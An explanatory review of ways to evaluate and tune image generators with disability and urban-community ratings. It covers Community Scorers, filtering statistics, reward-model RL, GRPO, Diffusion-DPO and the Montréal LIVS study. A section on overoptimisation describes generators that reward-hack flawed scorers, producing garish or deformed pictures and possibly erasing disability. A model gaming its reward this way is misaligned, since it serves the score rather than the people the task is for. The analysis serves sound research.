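*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), which covers the automatic grading of essays, follows a common convention that calls a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair" and one between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". These labels are only a rough guide, because kappa depends on how the scores are distributed and on how disagreements are weighted. In *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, Li, Gao and Yu (2023) recalculated one radiologist's agreement with a reference standard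 on 31 cases. They got 0.57 without weights, 0.67 with penalties proportional to the distance between the two ratings, and 0.75 with penalties proportional to the square of that distance.

### The test on new prompts

For the held-out set, the research team wrote 40 new prompts about blindness and 40 about dwarfism, which the two dwarfism communities shared. The new prompts are short, ranging from "A blind person" to "A blind cowboy riding on the plain", while the library prompts are long and often explain what the picture is meant to express. The same three generators made the pictures, and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of them for each community. The subjects overlap with those in the libraries because the researchers wanted to test whether a scorer could apply a community's standards to new prompts, rather than to wholly unfamiliar subjects.

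The researchers compared the scorers with five existing metrics and with Phi-4 itself, without any training on ratings. CLIPScore converts the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. VQ2 uses questions and answers to check whether the picture agrees with the prompt, and LLaVAScore has a multimodal language model rate the match directly. CAIRE retrieves background information to assess how relevant a picture is to a culture. Human Preference Score v2 is the general scoring model built on contractors' comparisons.

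| Kendall's tau with the lead's ratings | Blindness, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ2 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Untrained Phi-4 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The Community Scorer has the highest tau in every column. LLaVAScore is the best general metric overall, although CAIRE does slightly better on the blindness pictures. The scorers order about 61%, 68% and 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 58%, 60% and 67% for LLaVAScore.

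With around a hundred pictures per community, chance affects the results. To estimate how much, the researchers recalculated tau on 1,000 random resamples of the test pictures. The scorers' tau had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10. For blindness, the scorer's advantage over CAIRE is 0.05, well within that variation.

Testing three communities also makes it more likely that at least one apparent gain is due to chance. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by three, to about 0.017. The scorers' gains over untrained Phi-4 easily meet this threshold, with p-values of 0.0005 or less, but their gains over LLaVAScore do not, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. The paper's abstract says the scorers align "significantly better" with community ratings than other widely used metrics, which is too strong for the comparison with LLaVAScore.

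The paper attributes this to the small tests, which is probably right. All three differences favour the scorer, and combining their p-values with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling separate tests, gives about 0.02. The method assumes the tests are independent, but the two dwarfism tests share their prompts, so the combined p-value is less certain. The scorers are probably better than LLaVAScore, but these data can't show by how much.

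The kappa results are similar. The scorers reach 0.24 for blindness, 0.46 for short stature in Kenya and 0.44 for dwarfism in the US, while untrained Phi-4 stays within 0.05 of zero. For comparison, when the blindness lead re-rated some pictures six months later, her two sets of ratings had a kappa of 0.54.

The blindness scorer is clearly the weakest. The paper attributes a related result to more varied and complex preferences within the blindness community. But one person gave all of these ratings, so disagreement among members can't directly explain why they were hard to predict. The scorer may instead be weaker because dwarfism shows in body proportions, which a small model can learn to recognise, while a good portrayal of blindness often depends on details such as how someone's hands rest on a braille device. Johnson and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was bad at checking braille cells.

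### Why general metrics do badly

Most of these metrics measure whether a picture matches its prompt. For the test prompt "A person with dwarfism cooking", a picture of someone struggling at a counter far above their head is a complete match, but the lead might still give it a 1.

The same weakness appears outside disability. *Culture in Action* (2025) tested metrics on pictures of social activities from different cultures. Metrics that measure how well an image matches its text had correlations below 0.15 with human ratings of cultural faithfulness. ImageReward, the scoring model from Xu and colleagues, had a correlation of −0.08. Two multimodal language models given the annotators' questions reached 0.10 and 0.20. A more structured metric, which also penalises exaggerated and invented details, reached 0.42 and 0.47 in the corresponding comparisons.

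*CulturalFrames* (2025) gives a sense of how high such numbers could go. It collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 generated pictures from people in ten countries, each judging pictures of their own country. It used Spearman's correlation, which compares orderings, as tau does, but usually gives larger values. On overall scores, the raters correlated with each other at 0.42. The best metric, in which GPT-4o judges the picture and gives reasons, correlated with them at 0.31. Part of the metrics' apparent failure therefore comes from disagreement among the raters. The metric's reasons were further off than its scores. Other language models compared those reasons with the raters' complaints and rated the overlap 2.19 out of 5 on average.

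A model can get better at cultural judgements just by learning to judge images in general, which complicates the case for Community Scorers. *CulturalFrames* compared Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model, with UnifiedReward, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to judge images. The training data covered general content and didn't target culture, but correlation with the raters' overall scores still doubled, from 0.14 to 0.28.

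Some of the gap between untrained Phi-4 and the Community Scorers may arise because untrained Phi-4 gave nearly every test picture a 4 or a 5. Training on almost any set of honest ratings would teach it to use the rest of the scale. A good control would be a scorer trained on another community's ratings. If the American dwarfism scorer predicted the Kenyan short-stature lead's ratings as well as her own scorer does, the scorers would be less specific to one community than their name suggests. The paper's baselines don't include this comparison, although the data for it exist.

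The paper also concludes from Phi-4's poor results that general understanding of images and language isn't enough to evaluate preferred representation. One small model with a few lines of instructions is weak evidence for that. A current large model given the Community Library's descriptions, or a dozen of the lead's ratings as examples, would be a much stronger comparison. It might still pass too many pictures, as Johnson and colleagues found GPT-4o did for five of their six objects, even with a community's checklist.

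### Filtering with a scorer

In the filtering experiment, the researchers kept every held-out picture that a scorer rated 4 or 5 and discarded the rest. They counted pictures the lead had rated 4 or 5 as good, those she had rated 1 or 2 as bad, and those she had rated 3 as neither. The researchers had chosen the threshold using the validation pictures, so the held-out ratings didn't influence it.

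Untrained Phi-4 kept 95% to 100% of the pictures regardless of quality, so it was useless as a filter. The Community Scorers kept 69% to 90% of the good pictures and 20% to 50% of the bad ones, depending on the community.

| Filter | Bad pictures shown | Good pictures shown | Share of bad among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Untrained Phi-4 | 48 to 50 | 48 to 50 | about 50% |
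| Community Scorer, most favourable figures | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Community Scorer, least favourable figures | 25 | 34 or 35 | 42% |

The best figure for bad pictures and the best figure for good pictures may come from different communities, so a real scorer would fall between the last two rows. In the better case, fewer than one in five of the pictures users see would be bad. In the worse case, the filter would throw away about 15 good pictures, and two in five of the pictures users see would still be bad.

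The result also depends on the generator. If 80 of the 100 pictures were bad, 47% to 74% of those the same filter kept would be bad. If only 20 were bad, the share would be 5% to 15%. A filter like this is most useful for a generator that already portrays the community fairly well, and it can't make up for one that rarely does.

The researchers tested both the drop in bad pictures and the loss of good ones with McNemar's test, which looks only at the pictures that one filter keeps and the other discards. Because there were six comparisons, the threshold for significance was p < 0.0083. The drop in bad pictures was significant for all three communities, though only just for short stature in Kenya (p = 0.008). The loss of good pictures was significant for the other two. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. An advertiser who needs one picture can easily generate a few more,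 but a filter that removes a third of the good pictures from a training set wastes material that was already scarce.

The paper's statement that the best scorers mostly miss by a single point also needs qualifying. Every bad picture that passed the filter had a 1 or a 2 from the lead and at least a 4 from the scorer, a miss of two points or more. Between a fifth and a half of the bad pictures passed this way. One-point misses may well be more common overall, but the larger ones are frequent enough to matter, and they occur on the pictures a filter is supposed to catch.

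The paper presents the experiment as evidence of consequential validity, meaning that the scorer is reliable in use. But the experiment reuses the pictures and ratings from the agreement test and only applies a cutoff of 4 to the scores. No user saw the filtered pictures, and no lead compared a filtered selection with an unfiltered one. The experiment is more a helpful translation of tau and kappa into practical terms than a second piece of evidence.

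### The same generators in training and test

The researchers chose three generators because they differ in quality, and used the same three for both the training and the test pictures, so a scorer could do fairly well by recognising which generator made a picture. If the lead preferred GPT-Image-1's picture to Stable Diffusion's 70% of the time, a scorer that had learned only to tell their styles apart, and nothing about disability, would order 70% of those pairs correctly. CLIPScore and the other general metrics could not have learned which generators this lead preferred.

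Nothing in the paper shows that the scorers relied on recognising the generator, and the leads had good reasons to mark down a generator that draws poor hands or faulty canes. But the main results pool the three generators. Calculating tau separately for each one, or testing the scorers on a fourth, would show how much of the agreement remains. This matters for filtering because a product normally sorts several pictures from one generator, so recognising the generator doesn't help. It also affects how long a scorer stays useful, since newer generators make different mistakes.

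### One lead's judgement

Each scorer's lead supplied both the training and the test ratings, so the test measures how well the scorer predicts that lead's ratings, but not how well it predicts anyone else's in the community.

The researchers deliberately used only one rater per community, its lead. After the months of consultation, they regarded the lead's ratings as the community's negotiated position, and they thought adding other raters would dilute the judgement of the person the community had chosen to speak for it. This reasoning is coherent, but it makes the scorer's value depend on the lead's authority to speak for the community, and measuring agreement with the lead cannot test that authority.

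A scorer's agreement with the lead only loosely limits how well it agrees with other members of the community. Suppose a scorer orders 75% of pairs as the lead does, and another member agrees with the lead on 80% of pairs. If the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to where the two people disagree, it will match the other member on 65% of pairs. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. At 55%, the scorer would have mainly learned the lead's personal taste, while at 95% it would have missed that taste and learned what the two people have in common. Having a few other members rate the held-out pictures would narrow this range without reducing the lead's authority over the training data.

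### The pictures that leads never saw

The filtering figures describe only pictures that had passed the researchers' screening for offensive content. The researchers screened partly to spare the leads, citing research on the psychological burden of testing AI systems for harmful output. They were also more interested in getting good portrayals than in catching errors. Cecily Morrison, one of the researchers, says in Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* that removing offensive pictures is not enough: "We also have to get to good."

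The screening was incomplete. If ten attempts at a prompt all produced something offensive, the researchers picked one of the ten at random, as long as it contained nothing sexual or violent. The lead of the blindness organisation found a few images with blindfolds, some of which she overlooked the first time. A scorer's training data may have included a handful of such pictures, but far too few to show how it would score them.

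A product that used a scorer would therefore need another filter in front of it. Developers already have tools to filter violence and sexual content, but erasure is harder to catch. If someone asks for a chef with dwarfism and gets a chef of average height, a general safety filter would let the picture through because nothing in it is offensive. In the study, people with expertise in disability caught such pictures by hand. A scorer trained on few of them might give one a 4 because the kitchen looks tidy.

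## Adjusting image generators with community ratings

If only one picture in fifty shows a chef with dwarfism convincingly, a filter has to check about fifty pictures, on average, to find one. To make such pictures common, developers have to change the generator, either by reinforcement learning with a reward model or by DPO.

### A reward with a penalty attached

Both methods start from a finished generator, which can already draw shops, faces and daylight. Training for a reward alone can wreck those skills, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original:

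$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(x \mid c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a picture and $r$ is its reward. The first term is the average reward of the new generator's pictures. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new generator's mix of pictures has moved from the old generator's mix, and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

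Suppose the old generator shows the blind shopkeeper running her business in 20% of its pictures and being looked after by other people in the remaining 80%, and the reward model scores these 4 and 2. The average reward is 2.4. If training made every picture show her running the business, the average would be 4, but the divergence would be $\ln 5$, or 1.61. With $\beta$ at 1, $J$ would then be 2.39, slightly below the 2.4 from not training at all. The highest $J$, 2.82, comes from raising the share to 65%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best share would be almost 100%. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from a wrong reward model, but it also holds back improvement when the reward model is right.

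Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this for image generators in *DPOK*. They treated removing noise as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator uses the prompt and the current noisy picture to produce a slightly cleaner one. The reward model scores only the finished picture, and training then makes all the steps that led to a high score more likely.

The penalty is awkward to calculate because countless paths through the noise can end in the same picture. Fan and colleagues proved that adding up the divergences at the individual steps gives a total at least as large as the divergence between the finished pictures, and they penalised that total. Training minimises

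$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-r(x_0, c)\big] + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\Big]$$

where $x_T$ is pure noise, $x_0$ is the finished picture, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weigh the reward against the penalty.

One study used reinforcement learning to tune Stable Diffusion, with ImageReward as the reward, and compared this with supervised training, in which the generator imitates a fixed set of its own earlier pictures and gives more weight to the high-scoring ones. Supervised training often made pictures oversaturated, and it can only imitate what the original model already produced. Reinforcement learning generates new pictures during training, so it can reach portrayals that the original model would rarely produce. This is useful to a community whose preferred portrayals are rare, but it can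 also lead to pictures that the reward model never learned to judge.

### Comparing pictures within a group

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first developed for language models. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and training compares each picture's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

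If four pictures of the shopkeeper have rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, their advantages $A_i$ are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps that produced the last picture more likely and those that produced the first less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can change these probabilities, and the drift penalty applies as before.

Two papers brought this method to image generators in May 2025. One of them, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), dealt with an obstacle in newer generators based on flow matching. These follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, so there are no alternatives for reinforcement learning to explore along the way. Liu and colleagues added some randomness to each step and adjusted the path to compensate, so the overall mix of pictures stayed the same. They also used 10 steps per picture during training instead of the usual 40. The training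 pictures were rougher, but training was more than four times as fast and reached the same reward.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for three goals, with and without the penalty. The last two columns show an automatic measure of image quality, on which the original generator scored 4.07.

| Training goal | Goal score before | After, no penalty | After, with penalty | Quality, no penalty | Quality, with penalty |
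|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects, numbers and positions | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Correct written text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The penalty barely reduced performance on the goals and preserved the quality of the pictures, although training took longer. It also preserved their variety. Without it, different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures in a single style, even though the results in the preference row look safe.

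This kind of collapse is a particular danger with community ratings because a lead rates one picture at a time. A generator could learn one acceptable way to show a blind woman in a shop, repeat it for every user, and still earn a 4 for each copy.

The other paper, *DanceGRPO* (2025), applied the same approach to older diffusion models and flow-based ones, for both images and video. Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computation it needs. *OP-GRPO* (2026), for example, reuses images from earlier in training and corrects for changes in the generator since then. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), describes rapid growth since mid-2025, with applications in 3D models and speech. It also warns that visual models are more prone to reward hacking, and that a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which steps were responsible for the result.

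### Training on pairs directly

DPO gets rid of the reward model with some algebra. The generator that makes $J$ as large as possible has a known form:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

In the shopkeeper example, with $\beta$ at 1, a two-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of the better portrayal by $e^2$, from 1:4 to about 1.85:1, which is the 65% above. The formula can also be reversed to give a picture's reward, which equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the picture has become more likely, plus a constant shared by all pictures for the prompt. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the generator until the picture people chose has the higher implied reward.

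With a language model, this is easy to calculate. With a diffusion model, as *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains, nobody can calculate the probability of a finished picture directly. Diffusion-DPO, a method that Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, uses the generator's skill at removing noise as a substitute. It adds known noise to a picture, has the generator predict the noise, and measures the squared error. A generator that has become better at restoring a picture has, roughly speaking, become more likely to make it. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the loss in this form, with slightly different symbols:

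$$L = -\ln \sigma\Big(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t \big[(e^{w}_{\text{new}} - e^{w}_{\text{old}}) - (e^{l}_{\text{new}} - e^{l}_{\text{old}})\big]\Big)$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $w$ and $l$ | The picture that people chose (the winner) and the one they rejected (the loser) |
| $e_{\text{new}}$ | The squared error of the generator in training when it predicts the noise in a picture |
| $e_{\text{old}}$ | The same error for a frozen copy of the original generator |
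| $t$ and $\omega_t$ | The amount of noise, and how heavily that amount counts |
| $T$ | The number of noise levels |
| $\beta$ | How strongly a change in error counts |
| $\sigma$ | The Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a difference into a probability |

At the start, the two generators are identical, the square bracket is zero, and $L$ is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the error on the chosen picture has fallen from 0.1000 to 0.0998, and the error on the rejected picture has risen from 0.1200 to 0.1201. The bracket is now −0.0003. If $\beta T \omega_t$ is 5,000, $L$ is 0.20. $\beta$ has to be so large here because the changes in error are tiny. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the frozen copy keeps the generator near its starting point, since every improvement counts only relative to that copy.

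The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in error on the two pictures. If the error on the chosen picture *rises* by 0.0002 while the error on the rejected one rises by 0.0005, the bracket is again −0.0003 and $L$ is 0.20, even though the generator has got worse at drawing the chosen picture. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) identifies this problem and adjusts each training step so that, to a close approximation, the error on the chosen picture doesn't increase.

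DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new pictures, so the generator can't learn to exploit such a model's errors. But DPO trains the generator only on pictures that people have already compared. If none of them contains what a community wants, the generator can't learn it from those comparisons.

### How Montréal residents made the dataset

LIVS is the fullest test of DPO on a community's own judgements. Mushkani and colleagues contacted 100 organisations in Montréal, including neighbourhood councils, disability groups, faith groups and youth networks, and worked with 30 of them. Across six of their workshops, 28 people looked at pairs of images of existing public spaces and described their reactions. This gave 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. The researchers and participants merged these into 35 intermediate criteria, then used another workshop and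 34 interviews to merge those into six.

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | Use by people of all abilities, with features such as ramps, lifts and clear signs |
| Safety | Freedom from crime, hazards and harassment |
| Comfort | Seating, shade, shelter, cleanliness and protection from noise |
| Invitingness | Greenery, open layouts and other things that make people want to stay |
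| Inclusivity | No exclusionary design, and support for different cultures, religions and languages |
| Diversity | A range of social groups and uses |

In another workshop, 24 people wrote 440 prompts with the help of computer scientists and urban architects. GPT-4o added about 2,900 more. Stable Diffusion XL generated up to 20 images from each prompt, and software kept the four that differed most from each other, because participants had found the early images hard to tell apart.

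Eighteen annotators then compared the pictures in pairs. Each comparison used three of the six criteria, picked at random, because judging all six had tired people in the pilot. For each criterion, the annotator moved a slider towards the picture that did better or left it in the middle. The instructions asked annotators to spend 15 to 30 seconds on each pair and to judge from their own perspective rather than try to be objective. After cleaning, 35,510 comparisons remained for training, or nearly 2,000 per annotator.

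Annotators also had instructions to judge the space itself and ignore any people or animals in it. This makes sense for accessibility, where a crowd might distract from a missing ramp, but less sense for diversity. The paper defines diversity partly as the representation of different demographic groups, and the people in an image are the most visible sign of that.

### From sliders to a single label

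DPO needs one winner per pair, so the researchers discarded the strength of each preference and took a majority vote across the criteria, separately for each annotator. The vote therefore did not resolve disagreements between annotators. Suppose an annotator who uses a wheelchair compares two squares. She moves the slider slightly to the left for safety and comfort (−0.1 each) and nearly all the way to the right for accessibility (+0.9). The left square wins by two votes to one, so training pushes the generator towards the square she can hardly use, even though her average answer, +0.23, favours the right one.

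The vote also does not show which criterion decided it, as the paper acknowledges. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), a later account of the project, reports that training left out neutral answers, so the generator learned only from cases in which people expressed a preference.

The researchers set $\beta$ to 5,000 and trained on a single GPU for 1,500 updates of 64 pairs each, which is between two and three passes through the data. They also trained separate versions on individual criteria.

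### What the residents preferred

In a workshop after training, 25 residents compared pictures from the tuned generator with pictures from the original. They preferred the tuned generator 700 times and the original 300 times, and gave about 1,100 neutral answers.

The 2025 paper gives the total as 2,200, but the three counts add up to 2,100, which is also the total in Mushkani's 2026 account and in *The urban right to AI*. The 2,200 may come from subtracting the 35,510 comparisons used for training from the 37,710 in the whole dataset. With 2,100 as the total, the tuned generator won 33%, the original won 14%, and 52% were neutral.

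Among the answers that favoured one side, the tuned generator won 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 73%. The interval is too narrow, because it treats the comparisons as independent when each resident supplied an average of 84. Even so, the 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. If a neutral answer counts as half a win for each side, the tuned generator's share drops to 60%. DPO made a real difference, but in most comparisons the residents either didn't see it or didn't think it was enough to favour one side.

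Comfort and invitingness improved most, while inclusivity and diversity drew the most neutral answers. Mushkani and colleagues note that the criteria with more training annotations improved more, and suggest that further data could help. That may be true, but they can't tell from their results whether the number of annotations or the difficulty of the criterion made the difference. Every criterion had the same chance of appearing on screen, but inclusivity got fewer definite answers because annotators found it more subjective, and whatever made it hard to judge probably also made it hard for the generator to learn. Training on equal numbers of comfort and inclusivity comparisons would show which explanation is right.

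The pictures are a better guide to what DPO learned. The tuned generator drew clearer walkways and more seating, but it didn't reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. One test prompt was for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms. The version trained only on accessibility comparisons added more stairs. The version trained on all six criteria widened the walkways but still had trouble with ramps.

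A likely reason is that the original generator rarely drew a usable ramp, so annotators had few chances to prefer one. They could only choose between two pictures, and may have picked a bright open hall with an elegant staircase. Adding pictures with real ramps, perhaps photographs, might fix this, but collecting more comparisons of the same pictures wouldn't.

Mushkani later described a fault that the six criteria didn't catch. Prompts about safety could produce pictures with police or security guards, as if their presence meant safety. A square shown this way may look less safe to residents whom the police stop more often than others.

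### The same people set the criteria and judged the result

The researchers developed the criteria with community participants and then brought participants back to judge the tuned generator. This makes sense because the participants had worked out a specific meaning for "inviting" during the workshops and were best placed to tell whether a picture matched it, whereas outsiders would have used their own definitions.

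The test shows only that the tuning moved the generator towards the tastes of people involved in the project, and the researchers didn't run a separate test with residents who had no part in it. People who have spent months discussing benches and walkways may notice improvements that a passer-by would miss, or may simply like what they helped to make.

Two participants joined after the core workshops, and they rated the two generators about equally, while most of the others tended to prefer the tuned one. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that missing the earlier exchanges may have given them a different or weaker sense of what counted as an improvement. If so, it isn't clear whether the workshops taught people to see real improvements or made them want to find some. Two people are also too few to show that the workshops mattered. A better test would recruit other members of the same 30 organisations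 and hide which generator had made each picture.

Identity seemed to matter too, but no single demographic factor explained the preferences. Some annotators with mobility difficulties were more likely than others to favour the tuned generator, which suggests it had learned some cues about accessibility, but one annotator with a disability preferred it by a smaller margin than most. Annotators with mobility difficulties also tended to give lower scores for accessibility and safety. With 18 annotators split by disability, ethnicity and age, some groups must have contained only one or two people.

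### Overoptimisation

LIVS had no reward model, so it couldn't run into overoptimisation, the main danger of reinforcement learning. Every reward model overrates some pictures and underrates others. These errors roughly cancel out across a random sample, but training favours whatever scores highly, whether it is good or just overrated. The longer training goes on, the more overrated pictures the generator produces. Reward hacking usually arises this way.

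*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows the typical pattern. At first, the training reward rose together with a separate measure not used in training. Later, the separate measure stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because the reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people. It had also started to drift towards an anime style unless the prompt asked for realism.

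*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. Training it on Human Preference Score v2 made colours vivid and then garish, while the objects and their positions matched the prompt less well. After about 1,200 steps the scores collapsed. Training it on an object detector produced the right objects, but in plain scenes that did worse on quality and human preference. Combining the two rewards gave steadier results but removed only part of the problem.

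All of these rewards led to deformed pictures, with duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with such a fault. Human Preference Score v2 scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Training could distort bodies because the rewards barely penalized it.

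Hong and colleagues then used about 200 labelled pictures to build an extra reward. They automatically refined the instructions to a multimodal language model until it could distinguish clean pictures from faulty ones. It was right on 80% of the pairs, and adding the reward made the tuned generator's pictures more realistic in every set-up they tried. This is encouraging for community organisations because a community lead rates more than 200 pictures. The approach would need care with disability, though, because a detector that learned what a normal body looks like could treat the proportions of a person with dwarfism as a fault, and training would then remove those proportions from the generator's pictures.

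Training can still be useful when it causes overoptimisation. On a separate benchmark, every version that Hong and colleagues trained scored higher overall than the untrained generator, despite the faults.

A more accurate reward model does not remove the problem either. *DiT-Reward* (2026) introduces a reward model that predicts human preferences better than HPSv3 on four benchmarks, though both were trained on the same data. Using either model to train an image generator eventually led to reward hacking. Faces and objects turned stiffly towards the viewer, invented details accumulated, and images followed their prompts less closely. The two reward models had different weaknesses despite their shared data, so the errors came partly from how each model was built and not only from the people who supplied the preferences.

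One remedy is to stop training early, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this avoids the collapse without removing its cause. The drift penalty did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the reward rose just as high without the damage, though they still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. Another option is to split the single score into separate requirements. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained to score well on HPSv3 made a picture that scored highly but violated the prompt's instructions, and a checklist caught the failure.

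### If a Community Scorer became the reward

No published study appears to have trained an image generator on an evaluator built for one community, so the effects can only be inferred from the numbers.

In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the scorers' tau with their leads ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. If the scores and the lead's ratings jointly follow a normal distribution, a tau of 0.22, 0.35 or 0.50 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.34, 0.52 or 0.71. When a scorer picks the best of 64 random pictures, the top score is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The lead's rating of that picture should exceed her average by only the correlation times 2.34, or about 0.8, 1.2 or 1.7 standard deviations.

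| Scorer | Tau | Gain in the score | Expected gain in the lead's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness, Kenya | 0.22 | 2.34 | 0.79 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 2.34 | 1.22 |
| Dwarfism, US | 0.50 | 2.34 | 1.65 |

Even the weakest scorer would pick better pictures than chance, but two thirds of the improvement in its scores would not be real. Picking from 64 pictures is also a favourable case, because it doesn't change the generator, and the scorer keeps rating the kind of picture it was tested on. Reinforcement learning changes the pictures, so a tau of 0.50 on today's output is weak evidence of how well the scorer will rank the output after a thousand updates.

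A scorer with low accuracy could still work as a reward. Liu and colleagues' preference experiment used PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues' Pick-a-Pic model, as its reward. PickScore was no more accurate on its own test than the best Community Scorer was on its test, though the two results aren't directly comparable. The kind of error matters more, and tau doesn't measure it. If a scorer's mistakes follow no pattern that the generator can learn, they average out over thousands of pictures, and training still moves in roughly the right direction. But if the scorer consistently overrates something the generator can easily produce, training will make the generator produce more of it.

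A Community Scorer is likely to make consistent mistakes, because it learns from only about 210 pictures. The most worrying case is images that leave out a disability, because the scorers learned from so few examples of this. Generators probably find it easier to draw average-height people well than people with dwarfism. If the scorer rewarded the cleaner anatomy, training could teach the generator to raise its score by leaving the disability out. Using the scorer as a filter would let through only the erasures that the generator already makes, whereas training could make erasure the normal result.

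If a scorer has partly learned to favour the style of GPT-Image-1, training Stable Diffusion with that scorer might make it good at imitating GPT-Image-1's lighting but no better at showing a blind student at work.

The scorer's whole-number output would also work poorly with group-relative training. If four pictures score 4, 4, 4 and 5, their advantages are −0.58 for the first three and 1.73 for the last. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give the same advantages. A one-point scoring error would therefore affect the generator as much as a real difference between a terrible picture and an excellent one. If all four scores were equal, the generator would learn nothing from the group. Developers could avoid most ties by averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one. For example, probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10 for the ratings 1 to 5 give an average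 of 3.3. Small errors would still become large advantages when all the pictures in a group are about equally good.

Using the lead's ratings for DPO would remove the need for a scorer, but there would still be too little data. A hundred prompts with three pictures each give at most 300 pairs, and fewer after removing ties, while LIVS had more than a hundred times as many. Each pair would also compare two different generators, so DPO might mostly teach the style of whichever one the lead tended to prefer. It would be better to train on several pictures per prompt from the generator the developer wants to tune.

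A cautious first trial would use a short training run, a strong drift penalty and a separate check for whether the generator has stopped showing disability. The scorer's average would almost certainly rise during training whether or not the portrayals improved, so the lead would have to rate new pictures herself at several points, without knowing which version of the generator had made them. Those sessions should include sets of pictures from the same prompt to catch any loss of variety.

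## Who may speak for a community

If a designer at Microsoft thinks the picture of the blind shopkeeper deserves a 4 and the Kenyan lead gives it a 2, the Community Scorer is trained on the 2. A developer could defer to the lead for several reasons, and these reasons imply different views about who should rate images. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) sorts them into three accounts of what an annotator's judgement is for: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne's examples come from language models, but the accounts apply to nearly any training on human preferences.

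### Extension, evidence and authority

On the extension account, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. If the designers would have given the picture a 4, the lead's 2 is a mistake and the designers may change it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down annotator applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The hiring test for ImageReward's annotators, with its rule about eating noodles, worked much the same way.

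On the evidence account, the annotator knows something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as how people hold a braille device, or what a community thinks of a portrayal. Designers who ignored the lead's rating of 2 would be throwing away information. They could still set the rating aside if they had better information, such as a survey in which most members liked the picture.

On the authority account, the rating counts because of who gave it. A tenants' committee that chooses green for the stairwell doesn't have to show that green is correct. Similarly, designers should act on the rating of 2 even if they still think the picture is fine. One of Coyne's examples, a 2022 method called jury learning, fits this account awkwardly because a developer, rather than the community, decides which groups of annotators a model should follow and in what proportions.

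| Account | Who should rate | How to check the ratings | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree with one another | As a sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a group's views | A cross-section of the group, or people who know its views well | Don't use agreement with designers or among raters | As part of the finding |
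| Authority | A random or representative group | Don't use agreement with designers or among raters | As something to settle by a fair procedure |

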